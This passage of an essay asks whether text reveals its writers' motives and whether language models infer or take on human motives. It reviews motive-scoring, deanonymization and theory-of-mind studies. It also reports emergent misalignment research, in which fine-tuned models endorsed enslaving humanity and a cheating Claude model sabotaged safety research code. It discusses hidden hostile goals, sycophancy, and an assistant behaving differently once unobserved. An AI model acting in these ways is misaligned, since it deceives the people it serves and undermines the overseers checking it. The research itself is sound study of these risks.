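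A weak correlation can also mean that one of the measures is poor. Pang and Schultheiss compared six pictures in *Assessing Implicit Motives in U.S. College Students* and found that story scores depend on the picture as well as the writer. People's scores also change over time. *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions* gives a correlation of 0.71 between tests taken a day apart and 0.25 between tests taken ten years apart. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for unreliable measurement, though they had trouble estimating how unreliable the tests were. Thrash and Elliot (2002) questioned whether the two kinds of motive are independent. The best reply to these doubts is that story scores predict things that self-reports miss, which they couldn't do if they were mostly noise. This makes it likely that the stories contain information about motives that their writers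 don't report, but it doesn't show that the information is complete or that the three labels are the right ones.

### Scoring the stories by machine

Programs that counted telltale words never scored the stories well enough to replace human scorers. Language models do much better. Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, trained models on 85,028 sentences that experts had already scored. On stories from new people, the models' scores agreed with the experts' at 0.85 for achievement, 0.87 for power and 0.89 for affiliation, where 1 is perfect agreement. In earlier studies summarized in a supplement to the paper, agreement between two trained humans averaged 0.81, 0.75 and 0.82 for the same motives. Three new scorers reviewed sentences on which the models and the original experts strongly disagreed, and sided with the models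 85 percent of the time.

These figures are for a person's whole set of stories, so many small errors cancel out. For single sentences, agreement fell to between 0.65 and 0.74, even with improved models.

Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) trained a newer model on more than 350,000 sentences and report correlations near or above 0.85 with expert scores on examples from a standard training manual. Ring (2026), in *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, tested it on 1,358 sentences from the manual alongside two alternatives, including the models of Nilsson and colleagues. Correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 for the new model and from 0.59 to 0.71 for the others. One test sentence describes a memory of being pushed through the ice while skating, which made the friends laugh. Experts score it for both power and affiliation, and only the new model detected both.

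All three did worse on political speeches than on picture stories. *Motivational Computing* (Ring, 2026) adds that the new model has difficulty with idiom, metaphor and implied meanings, and recommends that researchers keep checking its scores by hand.

A model can agree closely with expert scorers and still measure motives poorly. Nobody knows how well the experts' scores correlate with the true strength of people's need for power, but suppose the correlation is 0.5. If a model's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.87 and its errors are unrelated to the motive, its scores correlate with the motive at 0.5 × 0.87, or about 0.44. A model that copied the experts perfectly would reach only 0.5. The new scorers who sided with the models were following the same manual, so their verdict shows that the models apply the rules well, but not that the rules are right. Nilsson and colleagues found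 stronger evidence that the models detect motives when they reproduced two of the classic arousal experiments. The models' scores differed as they should between people whose motive the researchers had aroused and people whose motive they hadn't.

### What else gets written down

Fiction is unusual because it often states the hidden motive next to the behaviour. A novelist can write that Emma smiled at her host and longed to go home. A model can learn a lot from millions of such passages about how a motive might show in behaviour. But the novelist decides what Emma feels, and may rely on the same shared beliefs about motives that misled Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Novels tend to explain what characters do by feelings such as boredom or passion, and rarely by influences like the position of the stockings on the table, which affected what the shoppers chose.

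Diaries should be more candid than most writing, and diarists usually write soon after the event. Samuel Pepys kept his diary in shorthand in the 1660s and recorded affairs that he hid from his wife. His first editor cut such passages in 1825, and the complete text didn't start to appear until the 1970s. Most diaries never become public, so few can reach a training dataset. Diarists can also record only the motives they have noticed.

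Other people notice some of the motives that a person misses in herself. In *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, thirty strangers watched recordings of people in a short, casual conversation and rated their motives. The ratings were related to how the people in the recordings described themselves and, for affiliation and achievement, to their implicit motives.

Several witnesses are better than one if they make different mistakes. If five friends independently judge why Ruth left a party, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. But friends from the same culture don't judge independently, so they can all agree and still be wrong. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in the 1960s that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present. Their participants insisted that the presence of others had made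 no difference to them, and people who only heard about the experiments predicted that it would make none.

The text that models learn from also includes Latané and Darley's results. The researchers had to count who helped and who didn't, but once they published the numbers, a model could learn about an influence that the participants had denied.

Writing meant to impress distorts motives in a fairly predictable direction. A job applicant who writes that she is passionate about warehouse logistics may mainly want the salary. Her letter is good evidence that she wants the job but poor evidence of passion, and a reader who knows what such letters are for can allow for this. It is harder to allow for what people leave out. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out in 2013 that "murdered" appears far more often than "blinked" in a huge collection of text, although blinking is far more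 common. The same bias probably affects motives. Revenge and ambition make good stories, but few people write about taking a seat because it was nearest the door. Many people also write almost nothing about themselves.

### Is text only a surface?

In item 32 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that words only trace our real thoughts. If anything, this overstates how well people's explanations of themselves reflect what they were thinking. When participants explained a choice they hadn't made, some of the reasons they gave could only have occurred to them after choosing.

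The picture stories are evidence against the further idea that people's hidden motives stay out of what they write. People who think they are writing about a ship's captain leave signs of motives that they don't report on a questionnaire, and software can find those signs. So a model could, in principle, infer some things about a writer that the writer doesn't know. But the signs are faint, and a scorer needs several stories from the same person to get three rough numbers. From those numbers, the scorer might infer that Ruth generally enjoys company, but not why she turned Daniel down on Saturday.

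The automated scorers also had help that a base model doesn't get, since experts had labelled tens of thousands of sentences for them.

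## What do language models infer about the people who wrote a text?

Andreas argues that language models can, in a narrow sense, model the people who write. On this account, a model predicting the next word sometimes forms rough, partial representations of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions. These representations then influence what the model predicts, much as the author's state of mind influenced the text.

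### An encyclopaedia whose authors disagree

Andreas's simplest example is an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two sets contradict each other. A single author writes each article by listing things they believe, without stating which group they belong to.

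Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. If an article opens with four statements from A, a B-author can't have written it. An author who believes everything would open that way only one time in 16, so the odds favour an A-author by 16 to 1, and the next statement has about a 97 percent chance of coming from A. A model that ignored the author would put that chance at 50 percent, since statements from A make up half of the encyclopaedia. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a model for inferring which kind of author wrote the text.

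Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe of its activity early in an article identified the kind of author 98 percent of the time. When he initialized the network with its average activity from articles by A-authors, it wrote as an A-author 89 percent of the time. Without this intervention, it would write as an A-author in one article and a B-author in the next, so it had no consistent beliefs of its own.

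He also surveyed evidence from real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its artificial neurons came to track whether a review was favourable, and could be used to sort film reviews into positive and negative with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas counts this as representing an intention to communicate an attitude. That seems fair, but the intention is shallow. A reviewer may praise trousers because she likes them or because the seller paid her, and nothing suggests that the neuron's value would differ between the two cases.

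Andreas's evidence about goals is weaker. It comes from a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered 38 percent of them truthfully after an ordinary introduction, and 58 percent after one that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". An introduction full of conspiracy theories reduced the figure to below 20 percent. The model may have inferred that the professor wanted to tell the truth, or it may have learned that accurate sentences tend to follow the word "Professor", which would produce the same improvement without the model representing anyone's goal. Andreas says the experiments reveal "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions.

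### Who wrote this post?

Facts about a writer, such as where she lives, are easier to check than her goals. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) tested how well nine models could guess attributes such as age, income and place of birth from 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that she lives in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make one. Even after commercial software deleted place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 guessed location correctly about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent, which means that many of the clues were indirect.

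The researchers labelled the profiles themselves, using search engines and forum names that the models didn't see, and tested the models only on labels they felt fairly sure of. The score therefore measures the models' agreement with careful human readers about writers who left enough clues for those readers to label them.

Scores on similar tasks have risen a great deal over the past decade. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports that a Gemini model identified social media users' interests with 76 percent accuracy, compared with 3 percent for a method from 2015, and their broad occupation with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 22 percent.

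Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had a better source of correct answers, which was 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers turned each user's posts into a profile without names, links or handles. An AI agent that could search the web then identified 226 of the users correctly and 25 incorrectly. A related test matched forum accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. A system built from language models found 45 percent of the matches, with 99 percent of its guesses correct, while an older method found 0.1 percent. The researchers caution that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are easier to identify than most people who write under a pseudonym.

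A model can do all this without representing a motive. If it infers from Ruth's posts that she earns little, it has some evidence that she refused Daniel's invitation because she wanted to save the taxi fare. But income is only correlated with thrift. A model that relied on income alone would make the same prediction for everyone in her pay bracket, including the many people who do take taxis.

### What was the writer feeling or trying to do?

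Researchers can check inferences about a writer's state of mind against the writer's own account. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to submit their own social media posts, 729 in total, and mark which of 27 emotions each expressed. Five language models and several groups of human readers then tried to identify the emotions. The models scored 0.40 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions, where 1 is perfect. Readers of the same age group, sex and race as the writer scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28.

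Readers similar to the writers did better, which fits the idea that people partly infer others' feelings from their own, though these readers may also just know the slang. Although the language models have no body or age, they beat both groups of readers, but they still missed half of the emotions the writers reported. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, except on emotions that left no trace in the posts.

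Creanga and Dinu (2026) came closer to testing whether a writer's goal can be inferred in *Reading Between the Lines*. They asked 55 people to choose a question, write a short answer by hand in a classroom, and then invent two other questions that the text could plausibly have answered. One person chose "Why do people get upset?" and invented a decoy about how small misunderstandings grow into big conflicts. Given the text and all three questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 at picking the original across 335 texts. Human readers scored 0.60, and a simple program based on word counts scored 0.35, about the same as guessing.

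This result is unusually relevant because the writers recorded their purpose before writing and the texts had never been online. The models might have picked the question closest in meaning to the text, since the true questions were closer than the decoys, but Creanga and Dinu found no correlation between this closeness and the models' choices. The models might also have picked the true question by how it sounded, since a question someone invents to start writing may sound different from one invented as a decoy. Showing the models the three questions without the text would test this.

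Even if the model used no shortcut, it recovered the question a text answers, which writers usually try to make clear. It didn't recover why somebody in a classroom wanted to write about people getting upset, which is closer to what scorers of implicit motives look for.

### What does a character believe and want?

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. In the classic test, a child hears a story about someone with a false belief. For example, Ruth puts her lunch in the office fridge and leaves, and Daniel then moves it to the freezer. A child who understands that Ruth doesn't know it was moved will say that she'll look in the fridge.

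*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the early debate. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new problems of this type, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such problems could make the earlier GPT-3.5 fail. In one problem, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still often reported that she believed the label. It had evidently matched the story to a familiar pattern instead of keeping track of what she could see.

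Recent tests separate recognising a mental state from using it to predict behaviour. In a typical problem from one test, SimpleToM, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. A model first says whether she knows about the mould, then whether she will pay for the crisps or complain. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered the first kind of question correctly 99.4 percent of the time and the second only 28.9 percent, worse than chance. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2 percent. The model could describe a character's mental state when asked directly, but often didn't use it to predict what the character would do, so by the definition used here it didn't reliably represent that state.

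A much more capable model did better on real conversations. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on dialogues from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. The models had to choose which of four descriptions matched what a speaker believed, wanted, intended or felt. Gemini 3 Pro chose the right desire 99 percent of the time and the right intention 98 percent of the time. The researchers then hid the dialogue, gave each model only a list of the speaker's mental states, and asked which of four continuations had followed. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80 and 87 percent, depending on the type of conversation. GPT-5 scored between 15 and 17 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

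Scores below chance mean that something about the wrong continuations led the models to choose them. The researchers had designed the wrong continuations to resemble the right one. When they replaced these with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored between 62 and 95 percent. The harder version is solvable, since a professional counsellor answered all 20 sample questions correctly and a second expert got 80 percent, the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

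The human baseline for the first task is less convincing. Crowd workers scored between 24 and 32 percent, close to guessing, but the people who checked the answers agreed with each other on nearly all of them, so the workers had probably stopped concentrating. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of mental states and people checked them, but nobody asked the speakers themselves. Gemini 3 Pro's high scores therefore show that it can agree with outsiders about what someone wants and use a stated desire to predict what they say next, but not that the speaker actually had that desire.

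*MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested motives more directly, with 600 questions about why characters act as they do and what they will do next. GPT-4o, the best of the 29 models, scored 81 percent, while human annotators agreed with the reference answers 93 percent of the time. The models had particular trouble with love and belonging, and tended to make characters too rational and idealistic. Asking the models to reason step by step usually made their answers worse. Because the correct answers were the ones most people would give, a model could have scored 100 percent while sharing every common mistake about human motives.

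Researchers disagree about what the remaining errors on such tests mean. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) argues that much of the gap between models and people comes from models' difficulty in turning a story into an accurate sequence of events. Once a model has that sequence, the gap in reasoning about beliefs is much smaller. In *OmniToM* (2026), Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues asked models to list everything each character believes in 895 stories. The best score was about 62 out of 100. The models often understood the facts of the story but failed to work out which characters knew them. These findings are compatible, because working out who saw what partly depends on following events. Either way, a model that loses track of what Ruth has seen will also misjudge her motives.

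### Changing what the model has inferred

Researchers can alter a model's representation of someone's state of mind to show that the model uses it, which a right answer alone doesn't show. They have done this repeatedly for beliefs. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that probes could detect, from a model's internal activity, what a character in a story believed, separately from what was true. Altering this activity changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates how other models work, reports that some of the components that move information between words carried the model's representation of what was true, while others carried what another person believed. Strengthening or weakening one group steered the model towards the fact or towards the belief. The mechanism emerged gradually during pretraining, the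 stage of next-token prediction, as we would expect from Andreas's argument.

Models may use some of the same mechanisms to infer what people believe and what they mean by what they say. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports "suggestive evidence" of this from both behavioural and causal experiments. If so, a model's ability to tell what Ruth believes may develop together with its ability to recognize that her "I can't" means "I don't want to".

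Models also represent facts about the person they are talking to. Yida Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that the internal activity of a Llama 2 chatbot carried information about the user's age, sex, education and social class. When they changed that information, the chatbot gave different advice, even though the user's words stayed the same.

There is much less causal evidence about inferred goals. Radford's neuron controls an attitude, and Andreas's encyclopaedia has authors with beliefs but no aims. A proper test would be to find the part of a model's activity that distinguishes a tired Ruth from a hostile one, and switch it from tired to hostile while the model reads her reply declining Daniel's invitation. If the model then predicted that she would also turn him down next month but would still accept dinner with someone else, that would be strong evidence that it represents her dislike.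 Balcells and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on beliefs about artificial processes, so the method exists, but it is difficult to get enough text from people whose motives are known.

### Simulating particular people

Predicting a real person's behaviour is a harder test than answering questions about a character, because nobody has made sure there are enough clues.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the researchers divided the model's figure by this one and reported a score of 0.85. A model given only a person's age,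 sex, race and political views scored 0.71. In games where people divided real money, however, the interviews did not clearly improve the model's predictions over these basic facts.

In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of 2,058 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins matched people's answers to new questions about 72 percent of the time, while the people matched their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time, figures similar to Park's. But many of the same researchers ran 19 further studies with such twins, covering 164 outcomes, and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between a twin's answers and its human's. The detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people differ from one another, but hardly improved their predictions of exact answers.

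Accuracy and correlation can diverge because people agree about a lot. Suppose 80 percent of people say they would return a lost wallet. A program that answers "yes" for everyone will be right 80 percent of the time, but it uses no information about any individual, and its answers will have no correlation with theirs. Correlation measures only how well a program predicts the differences between people, which their particular motives would help to explain.

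Some of the success also requires little inference. If Ruth tells an interviewer that she dreads parties, a model can predict that she will call herself reserved on a questionnaire without representing why she is shy, because people tend to describe themselves consistently. The simulations are good evidence that models can predict what people say about themselves, but weak evidence that they represent what moves people to act. The money games come closer to testing that, and the interviews helped least in those games.

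### Centaur and its critics

Centaur instead learns directly from people's choices. A team led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz described the model in *Nature* in 2025. They collected transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and fine-tuned a large Llama model to predict each choice. They then found that Centaur predicted people well even in unfamiliar tasks.

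Researchers compared Centaur with cognitive models, which are small theories written as equations, with parameters such as how quickly someone learns or how much they dislike risk. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44 on people left out of its training, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for the original Llama. Centaur therefore typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64 percent, while the cognitive models gave them 57 percent. It beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments.

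Critics replied that a model can predict people's behavior accurately without explaining it. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on a memory task in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and Centaur could repeat 256. Nobody would accept a theory of human memory that predicted this. Centaur had learned what people choose in particular experiments without acquiring the limits that make them choose that way.

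Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the task descriptions and left only the participants' earlier choices, and Centaur still predicted well. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always give the same letter, and Centaur still predicted the original choices in some tasks. People often repeat their choices or alternate between them in regular ways, so their earlier choices can be a strong cue to the next one. A model could predict that a participant will press the left button again without knowing that pressing it wins her money.

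Centaur's developers reasonably answer that scientists can use a good predictor to see how much they have left to explain. They compared its predictions with those of a simple theory of how people choose between two products, examined the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly, and improved the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The explanation is in the improved theory, which researchers had to construct and which a person can read and dispute. Centaur's accuracy is evidence that choices follow regular patterns, but it doesn't settle whether Centaur tracks motives.

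### Measuring a trade-off between honesty and kindness

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes language models using a cognitive model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech. In the cognitive model, a speaker wants both to tell the truth and to make the listener feel good. Researchers can use it to estimate, from the speaker's words, how much each goal matters to the speaker.

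Suppose Daniel bakes a cake and asks Ruth what she thinks. She would give it one star out of five. The model scores each thing she could say as

φ × ln P(one star | words) + (1 − φ) × expected stars

The first part is higher if Daniel would correctly conclude that she gives it one star. The second is higher if he would think she liked it. The weight φ runs from 0, where she cares only about his feelings, to 1, where she cares only about informing him. With some invented figures for how Daniel would take her words, the scores are:

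| Ruth says | Chance he infers one star | Stars he expects | Score if φ = 0.9 | Score if φ = 0.5 | Score if φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 25% | 2.5 | −1.00 | 0.56 | 1.72 |
| "It was amazing" | 1% | 4.9 | −3.65 | 0.15 | 3.00 |

If Ruth is blunt, she says the cake was terrible; if she is very kind, she says it was amazing; and if she cares about both honesty and kindness, she says it wasn't amazing. An observer can work backward from what she says about many cakes to estimate φ. The full version adds a third goal, to *seem* honest or kind, and allows for some randomness in her choice of words.

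In the original experiments, φ was 0.49 when people tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind. Murthy and colleagues gave similar scenarios to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models in the expected directions, but more sharply than they shifted people. Without such instructions, models that reasoned briefly before answering had a φ about 0.23 higher than those that didn't, so they leaned further towards informing the listener. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a lot of weight on *appearing* kind and little on either informing the listener or actually pleasing them, a pattern the researchers had predicted for sycophancy.

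The method can quantify a trade-off only because it assumes a particular way that speakers turn goals into words. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't avoid this kind of assumption. If a language model chose its words quite differently, the calculation would still produce a value for φ. The numbers describe a pattern in the models' choices, and Murthy and colleagues didn't look for anything inside the models that corresponds to the weights.

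They followed the weights through post-training in eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of feedback data and two training methods. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model, with everything it had learned from its original text, seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the training method did.

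## Does a model trained on human text acquire human motives?

A model can represent Ruth's shyness without being shy. But when the same model writes, its predictions about people become its own actions.

### From a prediction to an action

Suppose Ruth lets an AI assistant answer her email. Daniel's invitation arrives, and the assistant has written "Thanks so much for asking me, but I". As before, the model gives "can't" a probability of 0.6. A program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the reply and runs the model again. If the program picks "can't" and completes the reply, the email goes out and Ruth has declined. In training, the 0.6 was an estimate of what somebody had written, but here it is the chance of picking a word that largely decides whether Ruth declines.

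In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls a base model's imitation of human text a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. He thinks brains don't do this. When Ruth listens to Daniel, her brain predicts sounds, and when she talks, it sends commands to her mouth, with no straightforward way to translate one into the other. If she picks up Daniel's favourite phrase, Byrnes thinks it is because she wants to, perhaps unconsciously, whereas a base model imitates without wanting to.

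Byrnes attributes about 99 percent of the skilled behaviour of current language models to imitation. In his partly made-up example, an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult mathematical proof correctly. Next-token prediction raises the chance to 0.1 percent, training on human feedback raises it to 1 percent, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 percent. Next-token prediction therefore supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement.

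Byrnes argues that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour that the model copies. This is the least secure step, because a model might produce the same behaviour by other means. Ruth refuses because she is shy, but a model might reproduce her refusals without being shy, as Vafa and colleagues' model predicted orbits without using Newton's law. Byrnes himself warns that a model may not generalise as a human would, and that much of its training text is fiction or raw data.

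### Simulator, actress or character

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus gave an influential description of language models as simulators. The model governs the characters it writes much as the laws of physics govern events. On this view, motives belong to the characters and disappear when the scene changes. A character may want revenge, but the model will just as readily write a scene in which the revenge fails.

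Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress, who can play a character without sharing the character's motives. Zack Davis tests this comparison in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the word is a common nickname for whatever alien thing may lie behind a chatbot's friendly manner.

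Doomimir argues that predicting what nice people do doesn't make you nice, just as predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Being drunk, he adds, would only make the prediction harder. Simplicia points out that a network trained to predict the answers to clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, does learn to do clock arithmetic. Doomimir replies that arithmetic consists entirely of knowledge, whereas niceness requires more than knowing what nice people do.

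They disagree about what is doing the predicting. Doomimir sees no more reason for an AI's model of a nice person to take over the whole AI than for your beliefs about what your boss wants to take over your brain. Simplicia objects that this assumes an agent with its own goals that uses the model of the nice person, whereas a language model isn't an agent that has a model. Doomimir replies, "For now." He expects powerful systems to develop general-purpose search, which needs a goal to search for.

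Simplicia's argument is stronger for base models. Unlike an actress, who has a life before she takes a part, a network starts with random connections and no goals to hide. Doomimir's reply is about what further training may produce.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a third picture, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When people talk to a chatbot, they are mostly dealing with this character. Marks and colleagues say it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as it does for a character in a novel, even if the network itself has none.

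The three pictures lead to different expectations about what the assistant would do if, after handling Ruth's email honestly for a year, it learned that nobody would ever check its work again.

| Picture | Whose motives shape the emails | What it does when nobody is checking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Whichever character the text calls for | Whatever fits the story so far, which may read like an office diary or a thriller |
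| Actress | The model's own, behind the character | Stays in character until the role gets in the way of its own goals |
| Persona selection | The Assistant's | What an honest secretary would do |

An assistant that stays honest is consistent with all three pictures, since the actress may be waiting for a better opportunity. Simplicia complains that a theory about motives should make a testable prediction. Doomimir answers that a con man who repays $5 may only be hoping to borrow more.

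### Bad code and bad character

Under the persona selection model, if developers train a language model to give a certain answer to a certain question, we should expect the Assistant to become more like the sort of person who would answer that way.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they asked it eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't arise when the training data contained secure code, or insecure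 code presented as educational.

According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a Claude model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. In one test, it tried to sabotage the research code 12 percent of the time.

We can describe the proposed explanation using Bayes' rule. Suppose a model considers three kinds of character that the Assistant might be, and then sees it slip a security flaw into someone's program. With invented figures:

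| Character | Probability at first | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after one flaw | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 39% | 3% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 39% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 22% | 72% |

Careless programmers are far more common than malicious ones, but malice better explains a steady run of flaws. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters will supply it, so the flaws are no longer evidence for one over another. This would explain why the educational examples were harmless. Anthropic used the same idea as a remedy. When researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, it still learned to cheat but no longer expressed a desire to dominate the world. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in the school play.

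The arithmetic shouldn't be taken too literally. After seeing 6,000 flaws, a strict Bayesian would be almost certain of malice, but Betley's model still gave acceptable answers most of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think it's too strong to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence.

Two results count against the simpler explanation that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training, which the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. The educational examples also contained insecure code, but they didn't have this effect. And a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Erosion wouldn't explain that answer, because no safety rule had been making the model answer as if it were in the present. The answer makes more sense given that someone who uses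 old bird names is more likely to belong to that period.

Models can also pick up traits from descriptions. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. It had no examples of Pangolin's behaviour to copy, so it seems to have learned a fact about the character and then acted on it.

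### Preferences outside the role

Assistants sometimes talk as though they had human bodies. Claude has explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model that ran a vending machine told a customer that it would deliver a product in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. These slips suggest that the Assistant is partly built from human characters, but they are weak evidence about its motives, because a model can write about "our" craving for sugar without having any use for sugar.

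A model trained on human text can also acquire motives that people imagine machines having. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning as a remark about concealing its secret goal, the text it generated next gave that goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example from stories and essays about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged it.

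In their most interesting experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Claude will work out a probability with dice, which it likes. If it lands tails, Claude will help poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 variations that changed the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each. The base model treated the two results as about equally likely.

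A preference that affects what the model writes for another speaker is better evidence of a motive than anything the Assistant says about its feelings. This resembles the earlier proposal to test for shyness by seeing whether a model avoids attention whatever character it is writing as. But Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for the coin-toss result, which doesn't distinguish between them. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. The Assistant's traits may also have spread to the other characters.

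The network also doesn't seem to pursue goals whenever it gets the chance. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. If the network had plans of its own, it might have done something to advance them instead.

### Traits that exist before post-training

If post-training selects a character that already exists, researchers should be able to find the character's traits in the base model, and they often can. Marks and colleagues describe a study in which Miles Wang and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening the pattern produced more misaligned behaviour, and weakening it produced less. The pattern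 was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

*The Assistant Axis* found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Emotional conversations could push a model away from the Assistant's end of this direction, and the model then behaved less like an assistant.

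*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked at when persona vectors form. Researchers extracted them from models at different stages of pretraining, and even the early ones could still strengthen the corresponding traits in the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple probes detect emotion in base models as well as in post-trained ones; post-training rearranged this information but did not create it.

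*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tests a less obvious prediction of the theory. Amram gave a small assistant called Olmo a secret desire to harm the user, but told it to act helpful, harmless and honest because it had no opportunity to do harm. It then answered questions such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier. Amram discarded any answer that looked suspicious. He used Olmo's base model to estimate how probable the remaining answers would be if the assistant secretly wanted to harm the user, and how probable if it were an ordinary assistant. Using 30 answers at a time, this comparison ranked the secretly hostile assistant as more hostile than the ordinary one 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Amram asked the post-trained Olmo directly which assistant had written the answers,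 the equivalent figure was 36 percent.

So a hostile assistant's harmless advice contains faint traces of hostility, and the base model has learned enough about characters to detect them. But the hostility came from a written instruction. A motive that emerged from months of reinforcement learning might not match that of any character in the base model's training text.

Having the right representations also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes models trained from the start on text intended to give an assistant persona good values. At the end of pretraining, one of them scored 52.1 percent on a test of those values, compared with 49.3 percent for an ordinary model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. Apparently, a model can learn a character's values but leave them almost unused until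 something connects them to the assistant's behaviour.

### Desperation and calm

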